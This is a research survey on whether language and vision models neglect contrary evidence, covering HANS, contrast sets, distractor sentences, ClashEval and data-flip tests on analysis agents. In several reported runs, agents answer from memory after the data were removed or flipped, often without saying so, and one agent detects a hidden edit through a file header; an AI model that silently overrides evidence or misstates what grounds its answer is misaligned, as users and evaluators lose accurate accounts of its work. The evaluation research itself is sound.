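BERT didn't apply the rule uniformly either. It got 39% right on misleading pairs whose premise joins two nouns with "and", and 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues think BERT could probably represent the difference between a subject and an object, because it had done well on other grammar tests that require this. They think training on MNLI did too little to make it use that knowledge. If so, the failure resembles confirmation bias more than it would if BERT couldn't parse the sentence, because the contrary evidence was available to the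 model and had little effect.

### Small edits that change the right answer

HANS tests a rule that its makers had thought of in advance. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to name the cue. Experts change a few words in an ordinary test example, usually so that the right answer changes. In one example, "Should uniforms be worn at school" becomes "Should uniforms be banned at school", which turns an argument against the claim into an argument for it. Any misleading cues in the original are likely to remain after the edit and now point to the wrong answer.

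The researchers edited examples from ten datasets without consulting a model, so that the new examples wouldn't target one model's quirks. Producing a thousand examples typically took 17 to 50 hours. Model scores fell on all ten datasets, but by very different amounts. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while the score of a system that answered questions involving numbers in a passage fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The researchers also took the test themselves on four of the datasets, each judging only examples that someone else had edited, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

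Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of cases in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. This is a better measure of whether a model responds to the edit. Their clearest example is a parser, a program that identifies a sentence's grammatical structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones. If its mistakes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right only 17.3% of the time, as you would expect if it tends to choose the same structure whatever follows "with".

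Edits can also change one half of the input at a time. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people revise either the premise or the hypothesis of an inference pair so that the correct label changed. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. The larger drop for revised premises is consistent with a model that bases its answer mostly on the hypothesis, which stays the same when only the premise is edited. The data made this shortcut possible, since a separate model that saw only the hypotheses scored 69% on the ordinary test set, which has three possible labels.

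A high score on edited examples is weaker evidence than a low one. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model fails near a given example but can't confirm that it succeeds there, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Distracting sentences

The next kind of test keeps the right answer the same and adds a tempting wrong one. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph was John Elway. When they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a system that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean.

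To make these sentences, a program altered the names, numbers and adjectives in a question, invented an answer and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any statement that conflicted with the true answer. The cue is the words a sentence shares with the question, and the contrary evidence is the details that don't match, such as 37 instead of 38.

Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score (which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one) fell from 75.4 to 36.4. But Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered its score the most, and selecting cases by a model's failures makes its score harder to interpret. When they added one randomly chosen sentence instead, the same systems averaged 46.6. Even this milder test affected the systems much more than people, whose scores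 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

A single added word can have a similar effect. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, put words strongly associated with one label in front of hypotheses with a different label. For example, 96% of the training hypotheses that contained "nobody" were contradictions. On pairs whose correct label was entailment, the accuracy of the language model ELECTRA-small fell from 90.2% to 25.8%.

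They also tried random words, which lowered accuracy to 71.2%, so adding any word at all could account for about 19 of the 64 points lost. The right answer is also less certain than in the SQuAD test, because a hypothesis that begins "nobody a woman makes a purchase" isn't grammatical and a reader could reasonably take it as a denial.

### Birds on the wrong background

For images, the cue can be the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each type appears on each background, so the rare groups contain enough images to measure the model's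 accuracy on them.

A standard image network, ResNet-50, reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% in its worst group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, a 2023 paper on a related training method, identifies that group as waterbirds on land. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it mostly reflects birds on their usual backgrounds.

The network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It could do that by memorising those few images and relying on the background for the rest, so high training accuracy on contrary cases doesn't show that a model has learned to weigh contrary evidence. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to reduce the error of its worst group, with a strong penalty against memorising, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and average accuracy was 96.6%. The birds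 themselves therefore contained enough information to classify most of the difficult images.

### Scores from newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2020 or earlier and are far smaller than current ones. Some more recent work with HANS still uses older models. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding misleading cues in text classifiers, tests BERT. With standard training, BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. Training that corrected for the cues found by the new method raised the HANS score to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point. Both HANS scores are imprecise, with reported margins of 10 and 19 points. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) tests Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on HANS.

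These results can't show how a frontier model of 2026 would score. It would presumably do much better than BERT, but HANS has been public since 2019, and the model may have seen its templates in training. New sentences built on the same principle would be more informative.

Some evidence suggests that word overlap still matters for larger models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), which includes results from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, finds that accuracy on inferences involving metaphor tends to fall when the two sentences share fewer words. But sentences with less overlap also tended to be longer and may simply be harder, so this result doesn't isolate the cue as HANS does.

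Dataset builders can reduce the problem by measuring how well the cue predicts the label before they release the data. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that word overlap alone predicted the label with an F1 score of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard version afterwards. A model that relies on overlap would therefore gain less from it on the hard version.

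For models that take both images and text, the usual cue can be general knowledge about an object. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six such models on pictures of objects in an unusual colour (a blue banana would be an example). On clean images, the models reported the colour shown 64 to 79% of the time. When the prompt named an object that has a usual colour, they were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour in the picture. The image still had much more influence than the name.

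### Pixel perturbations are a different problem

The best-known adversarial examples in machine learning are images with a small amount of added noise, which people can't see but which changes the network's answer. If such noise made a model classify an X-ray of healthy lungs as pneumonia, the model would be fragile, but it wouldn't be dismissing contrary evidence, since a doctor would find nothing new in the image.

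Jia and Liang call a model oversensitive if it treats two inputs as different when they mean the same thing, and overstable if it treats two statements as equivalent despite an important difference. Their distracting sentences reveal overstability, which is much closer to confirmation bias. A model that gave the same answer to every input would be perfectly robust to pixel noise, but whenever an edit changed the right answer, the model would get at least one of the two versions wrong.

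The distinction is less clear when we consider which patterns a model relies on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the fault to patterns in the data that predict the correct label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of this work, stresses that these patterns also help to classify new natural images, so they aren't just accidents of one training set. On this view, the noise does change something that is statistically useful for classification. The explanation remains in dispute, and the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) indicates a rival one.

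Even if Ilyas and colleagues are right that adversarial examples exploit predictive but brittle features, the model is still giving those features too much weight. An evaluator measuring neglect of contrary evidence should therefore use changes that a competent person would recognise as relevant, and report robustness to pixel noise separately.

### Texture against shape

Researchers have also long disputed what a conflict between cues can show about image networks. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People chose the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that matched either cue. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%,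 and the other three networks also preferred texture. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a cue, chose shape 81% of the time.

This work has been influential, and the basic pattern still appears. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks mostly follow texture on its own set of images where texture and shape conflict, and that training with language shifts them towards shape.

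In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the original test skewed the results for both networks and people. The supposed texture often included colour and pieces of shape. It also covered the background, which gave networks more of it to detect. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

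Other work supports the first two complaints. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds that the images don't fully separate the two cues. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) shows that removing the texture from the background can raise a network's shape score, even though the object's shape hasn't changed.

The standard score has another limitation, because it leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

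shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that gives 22 shape answers and 78 texture answers on 100 images scores 22%. A network that gives 11 shape answers, 39 texture answers and 50 answers that match neither also scores 22%, although it has failed to recognise either object in half of the images.

Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time in ordinary photographs. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for smaller parts. They then measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept, and ran the same test on 20 people:

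| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape (the shape of an object's parts) and that modern training reduces this dependence. Reliance on each cue also varies with the task. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

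Comparing the columns directly is risky because the treatments differ in strength. On a sample of photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that almost the same smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for other reasons. The comparison between people and networks is safer, since both received the same images. The standard ResNet-50 also lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy after a shuffle that left the texture within each piece intact. The loss should have been much smaller if texture had been enough for it to recognize the images.

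Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles, as textures. A network that recognises small bottle shapes in such an image would count as preferring texture in their experiment and as relying on local shape in the later one. The later results weaken the claim that ordinary networks depend mainly on texture, but they don't show that texture is unimportant, because the standard network lost a fifth of its accuracy when only about half of the texture was gone.

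### Choosing one cue doesn't mean ignoring the other

When two cues conflict and a model must give one answer, the answer shows only which cue had more influence. Suppose a network treats elephant skin as evidence of 20 to 1 for "elephant" over "cat", and a cat's outline as evidence of 10 to 1 for "cat". If it starts with even odds and combines the two cues by Bayes' rule, it ends with odds of 2 to 1 for "elephant". It will answer "elephant" on every image like this and appear to ignore shape. Yet the outline has lowered its probability of "elephant" from 95% to 67%, and the network would identify the cat if the texture were missing.

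Removing one cue at a time can hide a model's use of both. In a normal photograph of a cat, fur and outline both indicate "cat", and either may be enough for the network to answer correctly. If so, it will still be right when either one is missing, and a test based on accuracy could suggest that it uses neither. Removal tests measure whether the model can manage without a cue, so a conflict test is needed to measure which one it follows when the cues disagree.

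A better approach is to measure how much weight the model gives each cue and compare it with the weight the cue should have. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* does this by giving models two slightly different values for the same quantity, one in an image and one in text. For example, if the image shows 10 centimetres, the text gives 12 and the model answers 11.5, the image has a weight of 0.25. The right weight depends on how accurate the model is with each cue alone, since a model that reads rulers badly should rely less on the image.

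The six models gave the image average weights between 0.01 and 0.49, while the proper weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. All six gave the image more weight when the proper weight was higher, but the two that were worst at reading the ruler also fell furthest below the proper weight. Their reading errors justified giving the image less weight, but not as little as they gave it.

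## Changing the evidence and checking whether the answer follows

Contrast sets test a model by changing a few words of its input. Researchers have begun to apply the same idea to AI agents that analyse whole datasets, though it is harder to tell how these agents reached an answer. An agent asked which gene marks a certain type of cell can load the data and compare the genes or rely on what it learned in training, and both methods can produce the same answer on a multiple-choice test.

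### Why one run isn't enough

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that a record of a single run, however detailed, cannot show whether the agent would have changed its answer if the data had been different. Two agents could issue the same commands, receive the same outputs and give the same final answer, even though only one of them would have answered differently given other data. A grader who sees only the record has to give both the same score. This holds even if the record contains a flawless analysis, because an agent can run the right calculation and then answer from memory.

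A no-data baseline, in which the agent gets the question without the dataset, is more informative. If an agent scores 95% with the data and 83% without, it can evidently answer most of the questions from memory. But it may still have used the data when it had them, and the baseline doesn't show what it would do if the data contradicted its memory. An evaluator has to change the data to test that.

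### Null edits, withdrawals and flips

Zhang and Li took their questions from BAISBench, a multiple-choice benchmark built from published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in each cell. Of its 193 questions, 22 could be decided by one calculation on the supplied files. The researchers dropped four of these because the files didn't support the official answer, which left 18. For each remaining question, they specified the calculation in advance, calling it the reference statistic, and then made three edited copies of the files.

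A null edit shuffles the order of the cells and genes and renames the donors. This leaves the evidence intact, so the answer should stay the same. A withdrawal removes the evidence for the official answer, for example by deleting a gene, so that the data no longer determine the answer. A flip makes the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes. Zhang and Li recomputed the reference statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked.

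They also had to keep the agents from finding out about the edits in other ways. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. After that, they ran every version, including the original, through the same program before an agent saw it.

The same agent then answers the question on each version, with the same prompt and no internet access. Language models vary from run to run, so an answer could change by chance after an edit. Repeat runs on the unedited files measure how often answers change by chance. For Anthropic's three Claude models in the study (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), two runs on the same files agreed 98% of the time, as did a run on the original files and a run on the null edit. Larger drops in agreement after a withdrawal or a flip are therefore due to the evidence.

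Zhang and Li combine the results into a measure they call evidence-grounded accuracy. It is the share of runs in which all of the following hold:

- the agent answers correctly on the original data;
- after the withdrawal, it changes its answer or states that the data can't decide the question;
- after the flip, it switches to the option that the data now support.

### A question about a missing gene

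One of the 18 questions asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The reference statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1 from the files. The flip swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so PAX7 looks like the endothelial marker.

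The study had 16 runs on this question, from the three Claude models, two GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI, and Biomni, a biomedical agent running on Sonnet 5. All 16 chose PECAM1 on the original files and on the null edit, and still chose it after Zhang and Li had deleted it. Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 wasn't in the dataset's gene list but picked it anyway as "the only option left", which Zhang and Li call noticing without acting.

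After the flip, 11 runs still answered PECAM1 and five switched to PAX7. Three of those five, all from Haiku 4.5, had also stated after the withdrawal that the data were insufficient to answer the question. Accuracy on this question is 100%, but only these three runs satisfy every condition, so evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16, or 19%.

The other two runs that switched, both from GPT-5.6-Terra, are consistent with reasoning by elimination. PDGFRB, TRDN and PAX7 are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can rule them out and choose PECAM1 without any measurement of it. This is sound reasoning if exactly one option is correct.

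Deleting the PECAM1 data gives an agent no evidence against PECAM1. An agent that already favoured PECAM1 has no reason to change its answer, though it should say that the data are missing. The deletion therefore tests whether the agent needed the data and whether it reports that they are missing. Only the flip supplies contrary evidence. Evidence-grounded accuracy requires the right response to both the deletion and the flip, so a low value doesn't by itself show confirmation bias.

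### Results on eighteen questions

The Claude and GPT agents ran three times on each version of each question. All figures are percentages:

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
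| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

Together, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without them, and their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. After a flip, they switched to the newly supported option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the rest, they chose a third option or gave no answer.

After a withdrawal, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They said in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those they gave the official answer anyway. Much of this seems to come from the answer format, which forced a choice. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never on intact data, and their credit after a withdrawal fell to 31%. The option made less difference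 after a flip, where agents chose it in 6% of runs, which is appropriate because flipped data do support an answer.

Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. This result doesn't support strong conclusions, because part of its lead comes from runs in which it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to say so, all the agents score between 17% and 28%. The margins of error are also wide, because there were only 18 questions. The 95% interval for how often an agent follows a flip is 30% to 74% for Sonnet 5 and 52% to 91% for Haiku 4.5. Repeating each question three times does little to narrow these intervals, since most of the uncertainty comes from which questions were sampled.

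### Hiding the gene names

An agent might fail to follow a flip in the evidence because it can't analyse the data, or because its prior knowledge outweighs them. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data files with an arbitrary code. The same calculation gives the same answer, but the agent can't recall anything about a gene called "G21386".

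Removing the names lowered the Claude agents' accuracy on these questions from 87% to 27% when they had no data, close to the 25% they would get by guessing among four options. When they had data, accuracy barely changed (94% with names, 91% without), so the agents could do the analysis. Without names, the share of runs in which they followed the flip rose from 58% to 93%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. One GPT agent went from following 53% of flips to 93%, and the other from 53% to 87%.

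Hiding the names helped less after withdrawals, where credit for the official answer fell only from 79% to 52%. According to their explanations, this was because the agents checked the three remaining genes in the data, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. They were again answering by elimination, but this time they used the data to do it, so "ungrounded" is a rather harsh description of the answer.

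One comparison in the study fits less well with the idea that stored answers were the problem. If they were, agents should have followed the flip less often on questions they had answered correctly without data. Instead, they followed it in 62% of those runs and in 57% of runs where the no-data answer had been wrong. But the two groups contain different questions, and one group may be harder to analyse. Hiding the names is the better test because it keeps the question and the evidence the same.

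### Is it reasonable to distrust flipped data?

A biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marks endothelial cells would probably suspect a labelling error. The agents sometimes reasoned this way. After one flip, the data showed RHO, a gene typical of rod cells in the retina, as most active in cone cells. Sonnet 5 concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from known biology. It was right about the column, since Zhang and Li had moved the values.

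Hiding the gene names can't resolve this objection. An agent that doesn't know which gene it is looking at has no reason to be suspicious, so a sensibly sceptical agent and a biased one would both start to follow the flips.

Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. This is a fair point, because a scientist who overrules the data is expected to say so. But the agents did give some indirect warning, since only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer after a flip claimed that the data fully supported it.

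The researchers' other reply is that agents followed biologically ordinary flips, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, in only 67% of runs, barely above the overall 61%. The results for individual questions weaken this reply. The seven questions about cell-type proportions average 67%, but the researchers say that two of them allow a second valid analysis. On the other five, the Claude agents followed the flip every time on four questions and never on the fifth, an average of 80%. On the eleven questions about genes, the average was 58%. Agents therefore seem to resist a flip more when it contradicts textbook biology, as the objection predicts, although five questions are too few to settle it.

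Wording the questions so that they are about the file, not the published study, would remove most of the justification for ignoring the data. "Which marker was used to identify endothelial cells?" is about the study, so knowledge from outside the file is relevant. "Which of these genes is most specific to endothelial cells in this file?" has only one correct answer after a flip, regardless of what the agent suspects about the labels.

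### When the score penalises following the evidence

BAISBench compares each answer with a fixed key, so after the PECAM1 flip it gives zero to an agent that follows the data to PAX7 and full marks to one that ignores the data. Across the questions, a randomly chosen run that followed a flip has a 0.11 chance of outscoring a randomly chosen run that didn't, counting a tie as half. If scores were unrelated to whether a run followed the flip, the chance would be 0.5.

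This is unsurprising for a fixed key applied to edited data. It is more worrying that language models acting as judges made the same mistake. They could read the agent's analysis, but they also had the key, and the corresponding figures were 0.12 for Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6-Sol. These rose to 0.83 and 0.73 when Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key wasn't enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer. Even without deliberate edits, a careful agent could lose marks on the ordinary benchmark, because the original files for the four questions that Zhang and Li excluded didn't support the key.

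The opposite problem appears in GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of synthetic genetics problems. Zhang and Li used four of them for which they could calculate exactly how an edit changes the correct answer. Agents can't remember the answers to invented data, and accuracy on the original versions was low (42% for Opus 5.5, 17% for Sonnet 5 and zero for Haiku 4.5). In one problem, the true difference between two groups was 2.40, or −2.40 after the groups were swapped. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 and then −1.87. It followed the evidence exactly, but both answers were too far from the truth to pass, so it scored zero twice, the same as an agent that ignored the swap.

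To detect cases like this, Zhang and Li applied the same flip to the agent's original answer and compared the result with its answer on the flipped data. The Claude agents' answers were consistent 53% of the time. Two runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so the agents responded to the flips about as well as their run-to-run variation allowed. Their low accuracy on GeneBench-Pro reflects imprecise analysis and is not evidence of confirmation bias.

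### Documents that contradict a model's memory

Many products built on language models search for documents and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If a document contradicts an answer the model learned in training, the learned answer is the favoured one and the document is contrary evidence. An evaluator can edit the document much as Zhang and Li edited their files.

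In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether six models changed their answers to match altered evidence, using nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They first asked each model the question alone, then asked again with a document that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. For doses, records and news, they multiplied the correct number by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. For names and places, they used a graded series of replacements, from plausible to joking. The city of Simferopol, for example, became "Sevastopol" in one version and "Simpsonsopolis" in another.

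ClashEval includes correct documents as well as false ones, which matters because a model that ignores all documents would get a perfect score on a test where every document is false. In ClashEval, such a model would fail whenever its memory was wrong and the document was right. This would happen often with recent news, where GPT-4o got 9% of questions right from memory and 97% with the correct article.

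The models rarely ignored correct contrary evidence. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o and Claude Opus each kept their own answer about 4% of the time, and none of the six models exceeded 7.4%. They were far more likely to accept incorrect evidence. When the model was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The standard prompt encouraged this by telling models to use the document to answer the question. A prompt that also invited them to use their own judgment lowered the rate.

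Models were less likely to adopt a value from a document the further it was from their own answer. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine in agitated patients was 20 mg, and the correct answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to match when the document gave 30 or 45, but went back to 20 when the document gave 300. Models also adopted the document's value less often when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10 percentage points of additional probability a model gave its own answer, it preferred the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

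Both patterns are what Bayes' rule would suggest, since an extreme value is more likely to be a misprint and a more confident model should need stronger evidence. But the models may not have moved by the right amount. They had no way of knowing that most of the test documents were false, so trusting the documents was a more reasonable mistake than the 61% figure suggests. Their confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. GPT-4o gave its answers about drug doses an average probability of 0.82 and got 58% of them right. A model with such inflated confidence would defer to documents too little even if it weighed them correctly against that confidence.

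Wu and colleagues tried to correct the models by comparing their confidence with and without the document and keeping the answer whose confidence ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, and it followed false documents about a third as often. But it also became about four times as likely to keep a wrong answer when the document was right. A developer who measures only one of these errors could easily make the other worse.

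### One passage or two

Earlier studies had found that language models mostly ignored documents that contradicted them. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces this to how researchers wrote the documents. The usual method replaced one name with another, which could produce a sentence like "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Given only that sentence as evidence, ChatGPT answered that the capital was Washington D.C. It is hard to call this neglect of evidence, because the rest of the sentence still points to Washington.

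Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a complete, coherent passage for the false answer instead. They asked eight language models a question, recorded each model's answer and its supporting explanation, and generated a passage in favour of a different answer. A separate program checked that each passage really supported its answer. They also dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, so that only firmly held answers remained. The measure was the share of decided answers that matched the model's memory:

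memorization ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + opposing answers)

When the coherent passage was the only evidence, models usually abandoned their own answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which tries to reconcile the literature, contrasts a 2021 study that swapped names, where models kept 47% of their answers, with Xie and colleagues' experiment, where 96% of answers followed the passage. An evaluator who edits documents carelessly could therefore see models keep answers they would abandon if the evidence were better written.

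When Xie and colleagues gave the models one passage supporting the remembered answer and one opposing it, the models tended to keep the remembered answer. The researchers call this a strong confirmation bias, but a perfect Bayesian might do the same. If the two passages are equally strong, they cancel out and leave the model as confident in its answer as it was before. Since the researchers had selected firmly held answers, that confidence was probably high in most cases, and the model should then keep its answer. To show bias, they would need evidence that the models gave the supporting passage more weight than an equally good opposing one.

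More recent work suggests the type of question also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the input included a highly plausible conflicting text. Like the ClashEval result, this is a failure to resist bad evidence. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, the 2026 write-up of a conference keynote, reports that documents were least persuasive on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Such resistance is sensible for disputed facts, since one document shouldn't settle a controversy, but it is a problem for changing facts, because those are where a model's memory is most likely to be out of date.

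Most of these tests leave out where a document comes from, although a model should trust some sources more than others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) begins to fill this gap with a framework for studying how a passage's source affects which of two conflicting passages a model follows.

### Familiar images with one detail changed

Pictures avoid some of the difficulty about trust, because a question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" is about what the picture shows. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, gave five models pictures of familiar things with a small change, such as a chicken with three legs, a puma with five, or an Adidas logo with four stripes. People checked every generated picture and rejected poor or debatable ones. The prompts were neutral and didn't mention the usual number.

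All five models answered every question correctly on unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, falling to 2% for counting animals' legs, and just under 76% of their answers matched the familiar count. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models recognised the objects, but not that they could count, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without looking at its legs. Part of the low score might therefore reflect an inability to count, and another of Vo and colleagues' experiments suggests that it does. They removed the background from the pictures, which left fewer cues to the usual number. Average accuracy rose to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35%. The remaining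 answers, about 27%, were ordinary counting errors, up from about 7%.

Still, inability can't explain why the errors with the background present were nearly all the same familiar number. Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, and it got 95% of the leg-counting cases right. The extra leg was evidently visible to the first stage of the models and had little effect on the final answer. (The effect doesn't need knowledge of the world, either. In a grid of dice-like cells where one cell broke the pattern, 43% of answers gave the number that the pattern predicted.)

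In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a larger successor with 1,469 altered images, including brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan than its surroundings. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Open models did worse, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL falling from 81.3% to 31.6%.

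They separate answers that follow the familiar fact from other errors, and for GPT-5 the figures were 51.3% and 2.0%. This split is less informative than it looks, because almost any clear wrong answer to a yes/no question is the familiar one, and the multiple-choice questions also offered the familiar answer as the alternative to the correct one. The prompts also reminded the models of the usual fact before asking about the picture, so some of the errors may be agreement with the prompt. The neutral wording in Vo and colleagues' study avoids this problem.

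To test whether models simply overlook the changed detail, Sun and colleagues gave them a cropped or enlarged view of the relevant part of the image. An enlarged view raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, and a crop raised GPT-5's by 4.5. Most of the open models gained nothing or got worse, and the average effect across all eight models was close to zero. Placing the original and altered images side by side worked better and helped seven of the eight, although GPT-5 gained only 7.8 points. These results suggest that many models have more trouble using the evidence than finding it.

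*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) keeps the image fixed and rewords the accompanying text to make the expected word less likely, much as hiding gene names removes an agent's expectations without changing the data. In one example, a girl smells a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her. Rewording the caption lowered the prior probability of the word "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". The paper's ten such cases show that an expectation can determine the answer, but they don't measure how often it does.

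Altered images are difficult to make because image generators also tend to draw the familiar version of an object. Vo and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked for an Audi logo with five rings, often drew the usual four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 altered counting images passed the checks, compared with 120 of 135 for colour. Some failed because they were ambiguous or of poor quality. A test set made this way will contain the changes that generators can draw reliably, and its results may not apply to harder ones.

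### False labels in training documents

In all these experiments, the contrary evidence is in the model's input. It can also appear in fine-tuning, when a developer continues a model's training on new documents. If a document contains a false claim and a label marking the claim as false, the label is evidence against the claim, and a model that learns the claim anyway has neglected that evidence.

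gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, tested this in informal experiments inspired by a paper on "negation neglect". Fine-tuned models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document below was false. They came to believe the claims significantly less when the label attributed the document to a known fiction author, or had a credible expert say that it was false. gabeorosan's guess is that models respond better to framings that resemble the text they originally learned from. If that is right, a test that uses only one form of denial could make a model look more resistant to correction than it is.

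## Evidence against the model's own earlier answer

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may have good reason to favour its training. Evaluators can rule out this explanation by inventing the subject matter. The model then works out an answer from facts given in the conversation, and the next fact it receives is evidence against that answer.

### How DERELAB works

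Sadhu and colleagues use a program to generate conversations like this. Most of the results below come from default reasoning, in which a general rule applies to an object unless specific information about that object overrides it. The objects have invented names such as "Zibber", so a model can't answer from memory.

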